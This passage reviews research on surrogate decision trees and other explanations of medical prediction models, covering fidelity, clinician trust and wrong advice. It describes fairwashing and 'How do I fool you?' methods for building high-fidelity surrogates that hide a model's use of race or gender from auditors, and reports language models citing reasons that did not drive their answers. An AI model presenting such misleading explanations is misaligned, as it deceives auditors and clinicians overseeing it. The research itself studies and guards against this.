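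After some thought, the physicians suggested that the extra diagnoses were a sign of contact with a doctor. Someone over 50 with high cholesterol who sees a doctor about a toenail probably also gets advice on preventing diabetes, which lowers the chance of a later diagnosis. People who stay away miss that advice. The forest's data didn't include the advice, so the forest linked nail fungus to low risk. Similarly, a well-known pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively. A hospital that used the forest to allocate preventive care might withdraw that care from patients whose risk was low because they had been receiving it.

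The researchers checked that the pattern existed in the patient data and not only in the tree. It also appeared in a tree for the second-largest provider, where non-smokers over 48 with high blood pressure were at high risk unless they had chest pain, muscle pain or a prescription for an antidepressant. To test the physicians' explanation, the researchers looked at patients over 50 with high cholesterol among the 9,370 patients of 375 other providers. Diabetes was generally more common among patients with more visits in the past year, as one would expect if sicker people visit more. But patients with no visits had a higher rate of diabetes than patients with one.

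This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the records didn't show who had received preventive advice. Patients may also return after a year away because they already feel ill. Either way, nail fungus lowered the forest's risk estimate, and a hospital would want to know that before using the model.

None of the features in this branch ranked among the forest's 40 most influential, so a list of top features would not have revealed the problem. Across all patients, abdominal pain had almost no correlation with diabetes (0.008), but in the older group with high cholesterol the correlation was −0.098. A tree can show a pattern like this because each branch describes a subgroup.

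The case shows that experts can vet a model by reading its tree, but not how often this works. Nobody knew in advance what faults the forest had, so there is no way to count the ones the physicians missed. No comparison group of physicians examined the forest without the tree. The pattern was also in the patient records, so an ordinary tree trained on outcomes might have exposed it too.

The physicians may also have been lucky in the tree they got. The 2017 version of the study compared ten trees extracted from the diabetes forest. With 2,000 invented patients per node, any two trees had the same question at an average of 52% of corresponding positions, and with 20,000 the average was 67%. The physicians' tree used only 1,000, so another run could easily have produced a tree without the nail-fungus branch. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that what people learn from a distilled tree may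 depend more on the sample used to build it than on the model.

Bastani and colleagues also interviewed 17 people in healthcare, finance, retail and other fields who used predictive algorithms or planned to. Most thought a tree of the whole model would be valuable. One physician described an early-warning system that tested well but failed in use, because unreliable timestamps had let it learn from information recorded after the event. The physician believed a global explanation would have exposed this, since the leaked variables would have looked suspiciously predictive. Staff at non-profits were less hopeful, because they had little experience making the predictions themselves and doubted they would recognise a mistake in an explanation.

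### The same model with race left out

Osbert Bastani, who worked on the diabetes study, also co-wrote *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), which provides the most direct evidence against trusting a clean surrogate. Lakkaraju and Bastani studied US bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. They had records of about 32,000 defendants, with 37 features each, and recruited 47 law students. Sixteen of the students reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the rest reported at least some familiarity.

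The students first chose which features a model should and shouldn't use. Their top choices to leave out were race and gender, and their top choices to include were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. It predicted correctly for 83% of defendants in the test data. They wrote it as readable, nested if-then rules so that they could show some students how it worked and find out whether they would accept it.

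They also built three surrogates of this model, all rule sets of the same kind rather than trees. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender appear | Jail and court record appear | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
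| Surrogate with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the approved features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Every student judged the same model. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but a difference between 9% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' reasons also depended mainly on whether they saw race and gender.

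Almost everyone who saw the surrogate that included race and gender rejected the model, which is how vetting is supposed to work. The other two surrogates had nearly the same fidelity but the opposite effect, so fidelity did not protect the students from being misled. It is uncertain how far this applies to hospitals, because the participants were law students making a hypothetical choice and the researchers had designed the surrogates to mislead them. A physician might also ask harder questions than an online survey allows.

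### When a clean surrogate is possible

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can hide a model's use of an objectionable variable. Suppose an objectionable variable and an acceptable one always have the same value. A model that uses only the objectionable one will then agree on every case with a surrogate that uses only the acceptable one.

Variables rarely match perfectly, so a second theorem covers the general case. An acceptable-looking surrogate of an objectionable model exists whenever

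L + 2R + A ≤ T.

T is the largest disagreement with the original model that the reader will tolerate. L is how much the best surrogate that can use any variable disagrees with the original. R is how much the best acceptable model, which can't use the objectionable variables, disagrees with the original. A is the extra disagreement from also keeping those variables out of a surrogate of the acceptable model.

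Suppose the hospital tolerates 5% disagreement with the ward network that relies on the number of blood tests, and that L is 1%, R is 1% and A is 0.5%. Disagreements can at worst add up, so the best unrestricted surrogate differs from the acceptable model on at most 1% + 1% = 2% of patients. A surrogate without blood tests can then match the acceptable model on all but 2.5%. The acceptable model differs from the network on another 1%, so this surrogate differs from the network on at most 3.5%. The hospital would see a tree that doesn't include blood tests and has a fidelity of at least 96.5%, which is within its tolerance.

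The outcome depends heavily on R. If breathing rate and blood pressure largely predict how many tests the staff ordered, R is small and a clean tree is weak evidence. If nothing else in the record can substitute for the blood tests, leaving them out of the tree should reduce fidelity a lot, so a clean tree with high fidelity is stronger evidence. Many measurements in hospital records overlap, so R is probably often small.

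### Choosing the surrogate that looks best

A company that sells a predictor has an obvious interest in which surrogate the hospital sees. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They wrote a program that lists many rule lists imitating a model and scores each by

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK,

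where lower is better. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get a given prediction, and K is the number of rules. The weight β sets how much fidelity the company will give up for a fairer appearance, and λ penalises length. A rule list is equivalent to a lopsided decision tree, so the method is close to the trees a hospital might see.

On US census data, a random forest that predicted high income had an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. The researchers found a rule list with an unfairness of 0.058 that still matched 90.8% of the forest's predictions. Gender was the second most influential feature in the forest and the least influential in the rule list. On data about reoffending, unfairness between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but only 74.8% of predictions matched, which a careful auditor might reject.

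In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tried the attack on four datasets from finance, marketing and criminal justice, using decision trees, rule lists and logistic regression as surrogates. The logistic-regression surrogates could be less than half as unfair as the model and still match more than 81% of its predictions on the reoffending data and more than 90% on each of the other three.

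Testing such a surrogate on new people or switching to another model didn't reliably expose it. On new people, its fidelity and unfairness stayed about the same. In one case, a surrogate that matched 95% of a neural network's predictions also matched 93% to 95% of those of three other models. Both studies show that misleading surrogates are easy to make, but neither used medical data or tested whether human readers would believe them.

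Auditors have some ways to detect fairwashing. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, though any imperfect surrogate will show some differences. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its formal model of an audit, that nobody can detect fairwashing without an outside reference, and proposes adding a second, trusted source of data.

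Something similar could happen without any intent to deceive. A developer who extracts ten trees and shows doctors the one that makes the most clinical sense is selecting for plausibility. If the network relies on blood tests, the developer is most likely to discard the trees that show this.

### Faults that nobody knows to look for

The law students had named race and gender as unacceptable before they saw any explanation, but a hospital often has no such list. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations expose a fault the reader doesn't expect. It covers heat maps, scores for named concepts, and rankings of the most influential training images, but not trees.

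The researchers planted faults in models that read hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For one model, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to judge bone age by the tag. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images switched its prediction to the category linked to that signal more than 85% of the time.

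Heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to highlight it for sound models that did not use it, so a reader could wrongly suspect those models. Neither heat maps nor concept scores reliably revealed that a model relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model on a scale from 1 to 5. With no explanation, the median rating for the faulty model was 4. Among people who didn't know what might be wrong, each type of explanation lowered the median to 3, a neutral rating. Among those who did know, only the concept scores led to a rejection, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown faults.

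A tree might do better than a heat map because its questions use names that clinicians know. The three physicians noticed nail fungus without being warned about it. But this only works for faults among the named inputs, and a model that reads X-rays has no variable called "hospital tag" for a tree to split on.

### How much a clean tree should count

A suspicious branch gives the expert something specific to check in the model and the data, as the physicians' branch did. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, and its value depends on how the hospital got the tree. Suppose a hospital starts with a 30% suspicion that a model has a serious fault. If 40% of faulty models and 90% of sound ones produce a clean-looking tree, then after seeing a clean tree the chance of a fault is

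(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16%.

That reduction is useful, though probably not enough on its own to approve the model. If the seller chose the tree for its appearance, so that faulty models also come with a clean tree 90% of the time, reading the tree leaves the chance that the model is faulty at 30%. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured the real ones for clinicians and trees.

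Experts can also ask questions about a model instead of only reading an explanation of it. In a small follow-up, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of their law students explore different explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model, a rate close to that of students who saw the model itself. But no one in the follow-up examined a fair model, so the questions about race may have made the students suspicious regardless of the answers. A tree forced to split first on the number of blood tests could mislead a doctor in the same way. Patients with many tests tend to be sicker, so the two branches would differ even if the network ignored the number of tests.

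A deletion test on that one variable would settle the question. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends a similar order for surgical AI. Clinicians first flag variables that could not plausibly cause the outcome but may occur alongside it because of how the hospital works. Developers then alter those variables and watch the model's behaviour. Clinical judgment also matters after the test, because unusual model behaviour can be clinically valid but rare, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out.

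The hospital can also build the trees itself if it can run the model on new cases. It could ask for that access before buying the model, extract several trees using its own patients' records, and give its clinicians all of them to read.

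## Do clinicians' decisions follow the fidelity of the explanation?

Clinicians' decisions probably don't follow fidelity closely, though nobody seems to have tested this by randomly giving clinicians high- or low-fidelity surrogate trees and recording whether they accepted or overrode the model's advice. In the closest studies with clinicians, their opinions of a model depended mostly on whether the explanation fitted what they already believed and whether the predictions were right. The only experiment that varied fidelity and recorded behaviour used lay people. It gives weak evidence that high-fidelity explanations made them follow an accurate model more often, even when its predictions were wrong.

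### Why a tree doesn't reveal its own fidelity

A doctor can't judge a tree's fidelity just by reading the tree, because fidelity measures how closely the tree's predictions match those of the network, which the doctor can't read. If the hospital installed a new version of the network but kept the old tree on the screen, fidelity might fall from 95% to 75% without any change to the tree's questions or cut-offs.

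The doctor can see whether the tree's prediction matches the network's alarm for the patient in front of her, but she can learn little from a few matches. A tree that agrees with 80% of the network's alarms will still match ten in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), while one that agrees with 95% will do so about 60% of the time. To distinguish the two, she would have to keep count over dozens of alarms. Even then, if the software shows the tree only with an alarm, she would never see the patients whom the tree puts at high risk and the network does not. And if the software hides the tree whenever the two disagree, which is otherwise a sensible precaution, every tree she sees will match.

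Medical knowledge doesn't help clinicians tell which stated reasons are faithful either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) checked which of the clinical concepts that language models cited had actually driven their answers. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms had, and the best category, anatomical concepts, reached only 31.8%. In one case, cardiac anomalies, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism affected the model's answer, but it also cited congenital dysmorphic features and maternal substance use, which made no real difference. A doctor reading the list would have no way to tell which concepts mattered. These percentages describe language models' reasons for their own answers, so they don't carry over to surrogate trees, but a clinician reading a surrogate tree has the same difficulty.

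### Showing doctors a fidelity score

An obvious remedy is to print the fidelity next to the explanation. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (*Is Ignorance Bliss?*, 2023) tried something close to this with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students, using heat maps instead of trees. They call their score a measure of faithfulness, but it measures local fidelity, the share of slightly altered copies of a case on which the explanation and the model agree or nearly agree.

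The participants imagined advising a company or regulator on whether to recommend image-reading models. One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. For each of four images, participants made their own diagnosis, then saw a heat map and a fidelity score for a model, supposedly a different one each time. The heat map highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one, and the score was either extremely high (0.95, for example) or extremely low (0.05). The researchers had invented the models and drawn the heat maps by hand, and told participants every model was 97% accurate. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

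| What changed | What stayed the same | Rise in doctors' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map highlights the relevant area instead of an irrelevant one | High fidelity score | 1.81 |
| Heat map highlights the relevant area instead of an irrelevant one | Low fidelity score | 1.11 |
| Fidelity score is high instead of low | Relevant area highlighted | 0.82 |
| Fidelity score is high instead of low | Irrelevant area highlighted | 0.11 |

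These figures cover only the doctors who diagnosed all four X-rays correctly. The first two differences were statistically significant. The third had a p-value of 0.0026, narrowly missing the threshold of roughly 0.0014 after correction for 36 tests. With so few doctors, the third result doesn't prove that the score had no effect.

Han and colleagues conclude that experts are biased because they judge a model by whether the explanation fits their knowledge and neglect whether it represents the model. This criticism is only partly fair. If a high-fidelity heat map highlights the wrong part of the lung, the model is probably relying on the wrong area, and a doctor should rate it lower. The doctors' mistake appears in the second row of the table. A heat map with a fidelity score of 0.05 reveals almost nothing about the model, so the area it highlights shouldn't affect the doctors' ratings, but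 it still changed them by 1.11 points. The low score reduced the heat map's influence by about 40%, when it should have removed nearly all of it.

The doctors paid more attention to the score when they lacked expertise in the task. Another task was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught the students to do but not the doctors. When the heat map highlighted an irrelevant area, a high score raised the doctors' ratings by a statistically significant 0.8 points. So the doctors could apparently use the score, but on X-rays they mostly relied on their own reading of the image instead. One wrote that seeing whether the heat map fitted the known diagnosis was "more important than any F value stats".

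A fidelity score would probably have less effect on a ward than in this study, because the scores would differ less. Where researchers have reported label agreement, clinical trees matched their models for about 78% to 93% of patients, a much narrower range than the study's 0.05 to 0.95. The doctors in the study were also judging whether to recommend an imaginary model, and made no decisions about patients.

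### An explanation that changed estimates but not trust

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, asked health workers to estimate two patients' chances of a heart attack in the near future. They recruited participants online and analysed the results for 28 of them: 20 nurses, 5 doctors and 3 people in other roles. For each patient, participants read the history, made an estimate, saw a prediction from the Doctor AI network and then gave a final estimate. One patient's prediction came alone, and the other's came with an explanation that Doctor XAI derived from a local tree. The order varied at random.

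Participants saw the explanation as dots and a short text summary rather than as a tree. Each past diagnosis was a dot, coloured blue if it had influenced the prediction. Yellow dots marked diagnoses that the patient didn't have but that would have changed the prediction.

The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002). The network always predicted a heart attack, which counted as advice of 100%. A nurse who began at 40% and gave the advice a weight of 0.31 would therefore end at about 59%. Without the explanation, at least half of the participants didn't change their estimates. The formula doesn't account for the direction of a change, so anyone who lowered an estimate after seeing the prediction would also count as having taken the advice. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

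Reported trust was about the same with and without the explanation (p = 0.88), and so was the change in participants' confidence after the advice (p = 0.87). Many participants were unhappy with the explanation. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found it time-consuming to interpret. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have concluded that the explanation made no difference.

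The study can't show whether participants responded to fidelity, because they all saw the same kind of explanation and the screen didn't show how well it matched the network. A less faithful explanation with the same coloured dots might have worked just as well. The researchers also chose only patients for whom the network was right, so every move towards the advice was an improvement and the study could not detect over-reliance.

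Clinicians' decisions may follow the fidelity of the explanation. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) cites a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more likely to comply with a request if it came with a reason, even a nonsensical one. But the quality of the reason mattered when complying had greater consequences, as it usually would in medicine.

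### High-fidelity explanations and the model's mistakes

Papenmeier and colleagues varied fidelity in an online experiment with 286 usable responses from lay people. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a model's label shown. The models were right for 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets. Some participants also saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced the model, some saw highlights on random words, and some saw no highlights.

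To check fidelity, the researchers gave each model only the four highlighted words. The model repeated its original label for 97% to 100% of tweets when those words were the influential ones, and for 72% to 77% when they were random.

Reported trust depended mainly on accuracy. Every version of the 97% model scored higher than every version of the 76% model, which in turn scored higher than every version of the 3% model. Fidelity clearly affected reported trust only for the 76% model, where random highlights lowered the average from 2.6 to 2.2. For the 97% model, the average was 2.7 with either kind of highlight and 3.0 with none.

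Behaviour followed a different pattern. The table shows the share of opportunities in which participants changed their label to match the 97% model's.

| | Influential words highlighted | Random words highlighted | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to the model's right label | 32% | 19% | 26% |
| Changed to the model's wrong label | 36% | 17% | 6% |

High-fidelity highlights raised acceptance of right and wrong labels by similar amounts compared with random highlights. An explanation with this effect might not improve a doctor's decisions on a ward.

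The second row of the table is weak evidence, because the model was so accurate that each participant had only about one chance to follow it into an error. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable. The 76% model made three or four mistakes in each set of tweets, and the share of changes to a wrong label was 11% to 13% in every condition. Random highlights seemed to make people more wary of that model. Participants who saw them dropped a wrong label that they had shared with the model 19% of the time, compared with 9% for those who saw the influential words and 5% for those who saw no highlights.

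Random words also tend to look like nonsense, so the experiment changed plausibility along with fidelity. A surrogate tree can look sensible but misrepresent the model, which is a harder problem, and the researchers recommend testing that case next. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) gave lay people strong, spurious or random explanations in an age-guessing task. Participants rated the explanations 5.37, 5.05 and 4.71 out of 7 respectively, and the faulty ones didn't significantly reduce how closely people's guesses followed the model. However, the results are also compatible with random explanations moving guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's predictions, so the study could have missed a real effect.

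### Readers notice how simple a tree is

People can see a tree's size but not its fidelity. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 57 psychology students learned to tell which of two regions a wine came from, using seven measurements such as alcohol and colour intensity. The researchers told them that an AI could do this almost perfectly. Some students had an on-screen surrogate tree one, two or three questions deep, and the others had none.

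Trust in the AI rose with the depth of the tree (p = 0.02). Students with no tree tended to trust the AI more than those with a tree one or two questions deep, so a very simple explanation may be worse for trust than none. Deeper trees match the AI more closely but also look more thorough, and either could have raised the ratings.

The timing of the ratings suggests that the tree's appearance affected trust. Students first rated their trust right after seeing the tree, before using it. They then classified 60 wines and learned the right answer after each one. Because the AI was nearly always right, this feedback also showed them roughly how often the tree disagreed with the AI, which a doctor on a ward would not find out. Yet their trust showed no systematic change afterwards. The students were about equally accurate with all three trees, although those with the deepest tree took roughly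 three times as long to decide as those with the shallowest.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) varied how closely an explanation followed the model in a study of 17 people with no background in computer science. A music recommender chose songs for them by combining the votes of 100 decision trees. Some participants saw a sample of the real trees, some saw a single tree trained on the recommender's outputs, and some saw a one-question tree trained the same way. The three lowest trust scores came from the group with the one-question tree. One member of this group couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanations.

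So people can notice that a surrogate is very crude, at least when they see it explain up to eight songs in a row. But the participants couldn't tell whether the explanations were inaccurate or incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues asked separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important. The two answers differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, even though the researchers had made some explanations accurate but incomplete and others the reverse. With four or five people in each group, these results are only suggestive.

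A tree's simplicity is an unreliable guide to its fidelity. In the tree for sudden cardiac death, the first question alone reproduced about two-thirds of the variation in the forest's predictions. A cardiologist who dismissed a one-question tree as too crude would underrate it. A tree with many branches, fitted to a complicated network, might impress her more even if it matched its model less closely.

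### More detail doesn't reliably win over clinicians

The students' preference for deeper trees may not extend to clinicians. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians different levels of explanation for breast cancer predictions. They found that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, used actual surrogate trees. They showed 14 doctors combinations of evidence about a neural network that predicted whether heart-failure patients would die within a year. The evidence included the network's accuracy, a description of the data, linear approximations, and trees up to three questions deep. The doctors rated their confidence in the network from 1 to 5, and 30 machine-learning experts guessed how an average doctor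 would respond.

The experts predicted the doctors' ratings poorly. They expected one combination, which included both the trees and the linear approximations, to produce the most confidence, but doctors rated four others higher. Doctors rated the linear approximations the least useful evidence about the network as a whole, while the experts had expected them to be about as useful as the trees. The longest combination produced less confidence than some shorter ones. However, the sample was too small for statistically significant results.

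Lahav and colleagues recorded confidence but not whether clinicians accepted or overrode the predictions, and they didn't report how well the trees matched the network. They also fitted a separate tree for each band of predicted risk, such as 80% to 100%. A doctor who sees a high score probably wants to know what separates high-risk patients from those at 50%, but a tree fitted only to patients in the top band shows just how they differ from one another, a limitation she could easily miss.

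Doctors seemed to gain more confidence from a tool that let them change a patient's features and see how the predicted risk changed. Like the Norwegian team's graph, this tool showed the network's own outputs instead of a surrogate's.

### Clinicians who didn't mind conflicting explanations

Disagreement between two explanations is one of the few visible indications a clinician has that at least one of them may be misleading about the model. Rahman and colleagues presented their 14 intensive-care clinicians with such disagreements. For one patient, the first explanation method gave the most weight to the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the second did not include it among its three factors. For another patient, both methods included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

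The clinicians were mostly untroubled, as long as the alerts were accurate. Twelve said they would use an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. Six said or implied that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations.

This is a reasonable attitude when the alarm is right. If the doctor goes to the bedside and finds the man deteriorating, the wrong reason on the screen matters little. But the researchers deliberately chose only cases with correct alerts, so the interviews don't show how clinicians would treat conflicting explanations of a false alarm. The clinicians were also giving opinions about a prototype, and may behave differently on a busy ward.

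Twelve of the 14 clinicians linked trust to whether an explanation matched their own thinking, and one senior neonatal doctor preferred one method's list because "it fits with my ground truth". *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports much the same from interviews in which clinicians examined patient scenarios. One participant saw no reason to distrust the model because everything fitted their own clinical judgment. As with the X-rays, the clinicians were checking the explanation against the patient and their training, and that check can't show whether the explanation describes the model.

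### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines clinicians, surrogate trees, different levels of fidelity and decisions about advice.

| Study | Participants | Explanation | Did fidelity vary? | Response to advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Doctors and students | Heat maps | Yes, as a stated score | Not recorded |
| Panigutti and colleagues | Mostly nurses | Highlights from local trees | No | Change in estimate; all advice right |
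| Papenmeier and colleagues | Lay people | Highlighted words | Yes, along with plausibility | Change of label; advice right and wrong |
| Zhang and colleagues | Students | Surrogate trees | Yes, along with detail | Not recorded |
| Kulesza and colleagues | Lay people | Real trees or surrogate trees | Yes, along with detail | Not recorded |
| Lahav and colleagues | Doctors | Surrogate trees and other evidence | No | Not recorded |
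| Rahman and colleagues | Intensive-care doctors and nurses | Ranked factors | Not measured; methods disagreed | Not recorded |

Studies of clinicians have not often examined the fidelity of explanations. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, names four factors that researchers often studied: clinicians' prior attitude to AI, their expertise, whether the AI provided an explanation, and whether the AI was correct. Only five of the reviewed studies measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

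The pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* showed with 59 nurses and 9 physicians that recording clinicians' decisions is feasible, but it examined the quality of the recommendations, not the fidelity of explanations.

To isolate the effect of fidelity, researchers would need two trees for the same network that are equally long and equally plausible to clinicians, but that match the network for different shares of patients, such as 95% and 75%. They would randomly assign each clinician one of the trees and show both correct and incorrect warnings from the network. If clinicians weren't told which tree they had, the two groups would probably behave alike except where a tree visibly contradicted the warning, since they would have little other evidence of the tree's fidelity. The experiment would therefore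 also need groups who saw the fidelity figure. A doctor who learned that her tree matched the network for only 75% of patients should rely less on the tree, but she might also override the network more often, which would be a mistake if the network were accurate.

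## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

In most experiments, explanations have not helped clinicians reject wrong advice. The useful experiments compare advice with and without explanations and separate the results for right and wrong advice. Adding an explanation to wrong advice usually made little difference, and in some studies it made people more likely to follow the advice.

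Almost none of this evidence comes from trees. Researchers mostly tested heat maps on scans, lists of influential features, or written reasons. Participants in the Doctor XAI experiment saw explanations derived from local trees, but they received no wrong advice. An effect measured with heat maps or text could be larger or smaller with trees. The reasons explanations failed are more likely to apply to trees, because they concern what a clinician can check and how convincing advice looks. Feature lists are the most similar to a tree's rules, since both name facts about the patient that a doctor can look up.

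### How an explanation could expose an error

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, set out the usual argument. A doctor receives unsafe advice and then sees an explanation of it. She notices a flaw in the explanation, or finds nothing in it that would justify such unusual advice, so she rejects the advice.

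Whether the third step is possible depends on the kind of error. Suppose the ward alarm is wrong about the man after bowel surgery, and the tree's explanation is his breathing rate of 27. If a slipped sensor produced that number, the doctor can count 16 breaths and dismiss the alarm. But if he really is breathing 27 times a minute because he has just finished physiotherapy, which isn't in the network's input data, the tree's rule is true of him and medically sensible. It then gives the doctor no reason to doubt the alarm and may make it more convincing.

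A surrogate tree is also limited because it gives the same rule as the explanation for every patient in a leaf. If the network flags 20 patients in a leaf and is right about 12, the doctor sees the same explanation for the 12 right warnings and the 8 wrong ones. She can tell them apart only by using information the tree leaves out or by finding that one of the tree's inputs is wrong.

### Heat maps that highlighted the wrong place

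The largest of these experiments with clinicians used explanations that should have been easy to reject. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians were also shown explanations of the predictions, in the form of heat maps.

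One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these explanations were obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice.

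| Model | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. Heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points lost to the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval is consistent with slight harm or with recovering more than half of the loss, but not with recovering all of it. Biased predictions shown without explanations reduced accuracy mainly by lowering specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

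A clinician looking at a heat map has to work out what a highlighted area means. If the spine is highlighted, they have to realise that the model is detecting bone density, and then that it is using bone density to estimate age. A tree would show the age question directly, as "aged 80 or over?" That might make this kind of fault easier to spot, but many clinicians would think age a reasonable thing to consider in suspected pneumonia, so the tree would also have to show that the model relied almost entirely on age.

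A smaller experiment also found little benefit from heat maps. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the heat maps could have helped in one group and hurt in the other.

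### Feature lists and poor prescriptions

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). The clinicians chose alone in some cases and saw a simulated AI's recommendation in others. Two-thirds of the recommendations were for a best choice and one-third were for a poor one, such as venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease.

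The explanations took several forms. An empty explanation was only a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature list contained four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation. A third kind was a set of prescribing rules written by two experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice |
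|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty statement | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. Unexplained wrong advice lowered the average to 0.298, and wrong advice with a feature list lowered it to 0.262, a significant drop from the average without advice. The difference of 0.036 between the two kinds of wrong advice is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the experiment can't show that the list itself did harm. It does give some evidence that the list didn't protect the clinicians from wrong advice.

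When the advice was wrong, clinicians did best if they saw the prescribing rules, though this difference could also be chance. A plausible reason is that the rules included contraindications, so clinicians could check the recommended drug against the patient's other illnesses. The feature list contained true facts about the patient but nothing to show that the drug was unsuitable. A surrogate tree looks like the prescribing rules but gives the same kind of information as the feature list, because its questions come from the model's outputs and not from pharmacology.

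Feature lists also made little difference in Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors set doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. An AI's suggested dose shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice, and by 85 ml an hour when the suggestion came with a feature list. Several doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible, which may be why the lists added no influence. Sepsis has no agreed best dose, so the researchers couldn't separate right advice from wrong.

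### Doctors who rejected unsafe doses

Intensive-care doctors can be good at rejecting dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor. A screen then showed an AI's suggested doses and four explanations at once: the most important features, the predicted change in the risk of death, how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, and the most influential cases from its training data. The researchers had made up the suggested doses so that four of the six suggestions were safe and two were far too high or too low.

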